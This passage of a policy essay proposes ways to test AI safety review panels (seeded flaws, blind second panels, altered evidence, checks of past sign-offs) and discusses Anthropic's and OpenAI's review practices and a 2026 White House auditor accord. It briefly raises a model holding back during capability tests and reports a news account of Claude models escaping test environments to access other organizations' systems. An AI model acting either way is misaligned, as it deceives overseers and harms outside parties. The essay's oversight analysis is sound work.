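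Larkfield could decide in advance that the search for counter-arguments ends when an outside challenger, with full access and a fixed two weeks, finds no new objection that would change the decision if it were correct. If the company stops earlier because of a launch date, it should say so in the record.

### Practice at Anthropic and OpenAI

In February 2026, Anthropic's policy provided that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each risk report, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The current version keeps this list, but Anthropic now promises only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which can come from the people who wrote the report. Anthropic's changelog lists an April revision to how it uses internal feedback, and describes that month's changes as mostly clarifications. The older wording was better for readers who want to know whether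 anyone independent challenged the report.

The feedback goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together with the report, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. So the drafters can't keep a criticism from the people who decide. But the policy doesn't require anyone to argue that the conclusion is wrong, nor does it require the drafters to answer each point.

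Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. Given what Nemeth and colleagues found, this may be more valuable than appointing a devil's advocate, because a group that large may well include someone who really disagrees. That person would still need a way to add the objection to the file before the decision.

An outside review is required only when a risk report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version has significant redactions. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request one in other cases, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should have reasons to be candid. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with the report's main claims. METR's reviews show that such comments can be frank.

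The timing of outside review is a weakness because the reviewers' criticism may come too late to inform the original decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic sends it to outside reviewers within a week of that submission. Their criticism can still improve the next report or lead Anthropic to reverse a decision. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

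OpenAI has a narrower duty to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Its Safety Advisory Group contributes to this record, and outside experts contribute "as available and appropriate".

The conditions under which a justification would fail mostly concern future events, such as someone publishing a trick that defeats the filter. A panel could list these conscientiously and never consider why the justification may already be wrong, for example because the testers weren't skilled enough to find the trick. OpenAI could cover both by also requiring the group to record the strongest reason to think that the justification fails today.

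### Larkfield's register of counter-arguments

A record of counter-arguments shows which errors the reviewers looked for, but not how large an error had to be for them to catch it. A finance director may write, "Sales could be overstated, so I checked the contracts." That check might have caught an error of $100,000, or only one of $10 million. To show how precise the review was, the director also has to state the smallest error the check would have caught.

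Suppose Larkfield's staff estimate that the new model speeds up AI progress by a factor of 1.4. They base this on a survey in which researchers report that the model makes them 3.2 times as productive, compared with the roughly ninefold gain at which progress would double. The panel's register has four entries:

| Why the conclusion could be wrong | What would show it | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
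| Researchers understate how much the model helps them | Timed tasks show a much larger gain than the survey | A trial found a gain of 3.6 | Refuted |
| Staff tested the model with poor tools | Outside specialists get better results | They did, and staff raised the estimate to 1.5 | Sustained, file corrected |
| The survey left out two new teams, a tenth of all researchers | The teams report far larger gains | Even a ninefold gain there would raise the original estimate only to about 1.5 | Residual doubt |
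| The model held back during the tests | Scores jump after further training on similar tasks | Nobody has checked | Open |

The first entry is useful because the staff also recorded that they had designed the trial to reveal any true gain of 5 or more, which is well below 9. The panel can therefore say that it checked for this error and would have noticed a dangerous case. The third entry also includes a size, because the staff worked out the effect of the worst plausible answer. For the second entry, the panel knows only that one group of specialists got better results, and a stronger group might do better still.

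The fourth entry prevents the panel from signing. The panel should use its one request for more evidence to have the staff run the training check and state in advance how large a jump in scores would count. If the doubt is unresolved 30 days later, the model counts as past the threshold, however good the other three answers are.

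## Testing whether a review reaches its stated precision

Larkfield's staff recorded their belief that their productivity trial would reveal any true gain of 5 or more. To find out whether they are right, an auditor has to test the review by giving the panel something it should detect.

Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, auditors test a control's design by asking whether it would prevent or detect material errors if competent people carried it out as prescribed. They test its operation by asking whether people carried it out that way. Anthropic's February survey had a design flaw, because its lowest answer option was "below 50%". The Nimrod's independent adviser supported the sign-off without reading the reports, which was a failure of operation.

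A review can pass one test and fail the other. For example, Larkfield's panel might find every planted flaw in a March week when it has little other work, then approve a real model in June after reading the file for only twenty minutes.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a flaw that someone places in review material to see whether the reviewer finds it. Larkfield's auditor takes old files with well-supported conclusions and puts one serious flaw into each copy. In one copy, the staff tested an earlier version of the model. In another, a summary table gives the pace of progress as 1.2 times normal, while the raw data in the appendix give 2.1. The auditor writes down beforehand why each flaw should stop approval, mixes in some clean files, and asks the panel to give a reason for every decision. The test measures the share of flaws the panel caught for the right reason and the share of clean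 files it escalated.

Suppose the panel catches 18 of 20 flaws. That is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so the panel might miss almost a third of such flaws or hardly any. To show a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, it has to catch 29 flaws without a miss. A panel that catches exactly 90% would do so less than 5% of the time:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

Good panels will often fail this test too. A panel that catches 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. The auditor can allow a few misses, but then needs more files to support the same claim:

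| Misses allowed | Flawed files needed | Chance that a 95% panel passes | Chance that a 99% panel passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |

If Larkfield can't test that many files, it should publish the catch rate its results support, which for ten catches out of ten is at least 74%. The clean files also need a sample size, since 2 escalations out of 20 are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 1% to 32%.

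Medical journals have run this test on experts who read documents, a task close to a safety panel's. Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent 607 BMJ reviewers papers that each contained nine major errors. On the first paper, reviewers found fewer than three of the nine on average, and training helped only slightly. Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, sent an invented paper to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal, and 68% of the 203 who responded didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Peer reviewers work alone and unpaid, so a safety panel with more time should do better, but these results are a good reason not to assume a rate of 90% without testing.

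### Reviewers who recognise the test

Many airports continually seed errors through threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security screener reports it. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport and cite earlier studies with rates of about 80% and 90%. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

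Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images, and 34% looked unrealistic because of a badly placed object or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags. If screeners caught every unrealistic image because it looked fake, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean a hit rate of about 82% on the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, because screeners found two-thirds of the images realistic.

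Frequent test images also make screeners more willing to raise the alarm. Screeners tend to miss more threats when threats are rare, as real ones are, and the added images partly correct for this. A safety panel that knows half its practice files contain flaws will likewise be more suspicious than it is with a real file, so the test may overstate its usual hit rate. The auditor should keep flawed files in the minority, though that means preparing many more clean ones.

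Covert tests can give far worse results. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons or explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the investigators tested whole checkpoints in another country, including searches of people. But projection scores alone would have given an airport little warning of such a result.

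Forensic laboratories have a better record of keeping tests secret. Staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center prepare mock cases and send them in as ordinary police work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl et al., 2020) reports that the center submitted 973 blind samples from 2015 to 2018, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests. *Blind Testing in Firearms* (Neuman et al., 2022) reports no wrong conclusions in 51 blind cases, but examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. An auditor who counted only errors would have missed this, and would also miss it if a safety panel avoided every wrong approval by asking for more evidence each time, as a panel could.

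Larkfield's auditor can ask the panel after each file whether it suspected a test. If the panel caught all 29 flaws but recognised 10 of the files as tests, the other 19 are only enough to show a detection rate of at least about 85%.

Hiding a test is harder at Larkfield than in Houston, because the panel decides on perhaps four real models a year and knows each by name. The auditor could alter one appendix of a real file, leave a sealed note of the change with someone outside the panel, and restore the correct version before any decision takes effect. This tests the panel in operation, which practice files can't do. But at four models a year, the auditor would need more than seven years to collect 29 results.

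As with the 300 clean attacks, even a perfect score covers only the kinds of flaws that the auditor thought of.

### A blind second panel

The auditor can also give a real file to a second panel that doesn't know what the first decided. Because this test doesn't rely on invented flaws, it can expose errors the auditor didn't foresee. The auditor can calculate kappa from the resulting table of agreements and disagreements, and can use the reasons behind each disagreement to find which part of the file the panels read differently.

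The organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, ran this test in 2014 by sending 166 papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. The committees agreed on 74% of the papers, but kappa is roughly 0.33. They had limited places to fill, so many of the disagreements were probably over borderline papers.

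Second readers are much better at catching mistakes when the mistakes are individual slips. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, Ulery and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different people, and missed 7.5% of the true matches. Other examiners who independently compared the same pairs caught all of the false matches and most of the missed matches.

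Larkfield's two panels may not be fully independent, since they read the same survey. To check, the auditor can give both panels the seeded files. If each panel catches 90% of the flaws and their misses are unrelated, they should disagree on about 18% of the flawed files and both miss about 1%. If they rarely disagree and both miss the same 10%, they share a blind spot, and their agreement on real files is weak evidence.

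METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to this test in AI safety, but they aren't blind, because METR reads Anthropic's conclusion along with the evidence. Anthropic could instead send the evidence first without its own ratings, record METR's ratings, and then send the full report. Removing the conclusions from some sections would be hard, but Anthropic could at least do this with survey data and test results.

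### Changing one piece of evidence

A review that depends on the evidence should reach a different decision when the evidence changes enough. To test this, the auditor prepares several versions of a file that differ in one important result and gives each version to reviewers who haven't seen the others. The reviewers only have to give the altered result its proper weight, because it contains no mistake for them to find.

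By changing the result in steps, the auditor can measure precision directly. Suppose Larkfield's auditor prepares 60 short extracts from files, based on different fictional models, in which the evidence supports paces of progress from 1.4 to 3 times normal. The panel reads five extracts a month for a year, at about an hour each, with these invented results:

| Pace of progress that the evidence supports | Extracts escalated |
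|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2 of 15 |
| 1.8 | 6 of 15 |
| 2.2 | 11 of 15 |
| 3.0 | 15 of 15 |

A standard curve fitted to these results reaches a 90% escalation rate at a pace of about 2.5. Larkfield said its panel reliably escalates any model at 2 or above, but at 2 the curve gives a rate of a little under 60%. The review is therefore less precise than Larkfield said. Because the auditor has only 60 results, a cautious estimate of the pace at which the panel reliably escalates models would be higher than 2.5.

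As with cracks, fitting a curve takes fewer files than testing each level separately, which would need at least 29 files per level. The US military's handbook on crack inspection, MIL-HDBK-1823A, recommends at least 60 flaws when inspectors report only a hit or a miss. Fitting a curve requires assuming that the panel's escalation rate rises smoothly with the pace of progress.

The auditor can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the planned launch date or the name of the person who wrote the file. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts this way. Each expert saw a pair of prints that they had declared a match in a real case years earlier, but was falsely told that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Four of the five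 no longer called it a match. With only five experts, the true rate of reversals is very uncertain, but even one would have been worrying.

An altered file can mislead the auditor as well as the panel. If only the survey changes, it may contradict the test results, and the panel may escalate for that reason. The decision may also rightly stay the same because other evidence outweighs the altered result. So the auditor has to work out beforehand, from Larkfield's written criterion, which decision each version of the file should lead to. If two auditors can't agree on that, the problem is in the criterion.

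### Past sign-offs and later findings

In the fourth test, the auditor lists every past sign-off, collects what people have learned since, and marks which conclusions turned out to be wrong. For example, outside specialists may have got much better results from the model, or a customer may have found a way around its safeguards. Similarly, in financial auditing, when a company restates old accounts to correct a material error, the PCAOB treats this as an indicator of a material weakness in the company's controls.

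A panel's clean record over a few years is weak evidence that its reviews are sound. Suppose Larkfield's panel approved eight models in two years and nobody has found a reason to reverse any of the approvals. With the earlier figures, in which one model in ten is past the threshold, about 1.2% of the sound panel's approvals are wrong, compared with 5.8% of the weak panel's. Over eight approvals, the sound panel would have a clean record 91% of the time and the weak panel 62% of the time. It would take about 50 approvals, or more than twelve years at this rate, before the weak panel became unlikely to have a clean record, and longer if some wrong approvals never came to light.

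Escalations are harder to check than approvals. If Larkfield adds safeguards to a model or never releases it, nobody may learn whether the escalation was necessary. To find out, the company would have to keep testing such models internally, which costs money and has no commercial benefit.

An auditor can still learn from a single failure by checking whether the file contained a warning. Hindsight makes warnings look obvious, so the auditor should mix the old file with files for models that caused no trouble and give them all to readers who don't know the outcomes. If most of those readers would have stopped the model, the original panel probably carried out the review badly. If they would have approved it too, the file lacked the necessary evidence, and the review has to be redesigned.

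Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four recent cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. An auditor could use these cases to test the reviews by asking who had judged each environment secure and what evidence they had seen.

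Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, includes a limited form of this test. When Anthropic deploys certain models internally between risk reports, its next report must explain how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given new information. Anthropic must also discuss noteworthy cases where its safeguards differed from its descriptions of them, which provides evidence of how the safeguards operated in practice. But Anthropic judges its own decisions, and it doesn't promise to show the old files to anyone unaware of the outcome.

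### What outside reviewers have to check

Under the same version of the policy, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to assess whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer can therefore confirm that the risk report came out on time and went to the right people, which tests operation in a narrow sense. The company could still pass if the panel behind a report followed every step but missed all the seeded flaws.

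The external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports assess the substance of one report at a time, so a reviewer who finds a report convincing doesn't learn how often the same process would produce a convincing report about a dangerous model.

Six companies will soon have another kind of outside reviewer. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to Mascellino, each company should set up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team to check that the controls run as intended. An independent auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

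The companies agreed in December to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). They also aim to have the board committees meet by January 31 to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work.

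Under the deadlines, the companies may hire auditors a month before the minimum standards exist, although ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria first. The auditor's task has also become less clear. Under the September accord, the auditor was to assess the controls, but the December statement refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor who monitors the model is another reviewer, so somebody else has to test whether that auditor would notice a problem.

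Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord also doesn't define who counts as a qualified auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these points undefined. A firm that helped design a company's controls could later assess them, or an auditor could accept a scope so narrow that a favorable report provides little information about the main risks.

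The minimum standards could close part of this gap by treating each safety sign-off as a control and requiring the company to state how precise the sign-off is. The auditor could then test that claim. For Larkfield, the claim would be that its panel escalates at least 90% of models at or above twice the normal pace of progress, and no more than 10% of the rest. The auditor should choose and keep the test files, because a company that writes its own can make them easy.

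Anthropic could add the same tests to its annual review without changing the review's scope. Its policy could require reviewers to read 30 seeded files a year and the company to publish how many flaws they caught. Both requirements would be procedural commitments, so the third party could check them without judging whether any model is safe.
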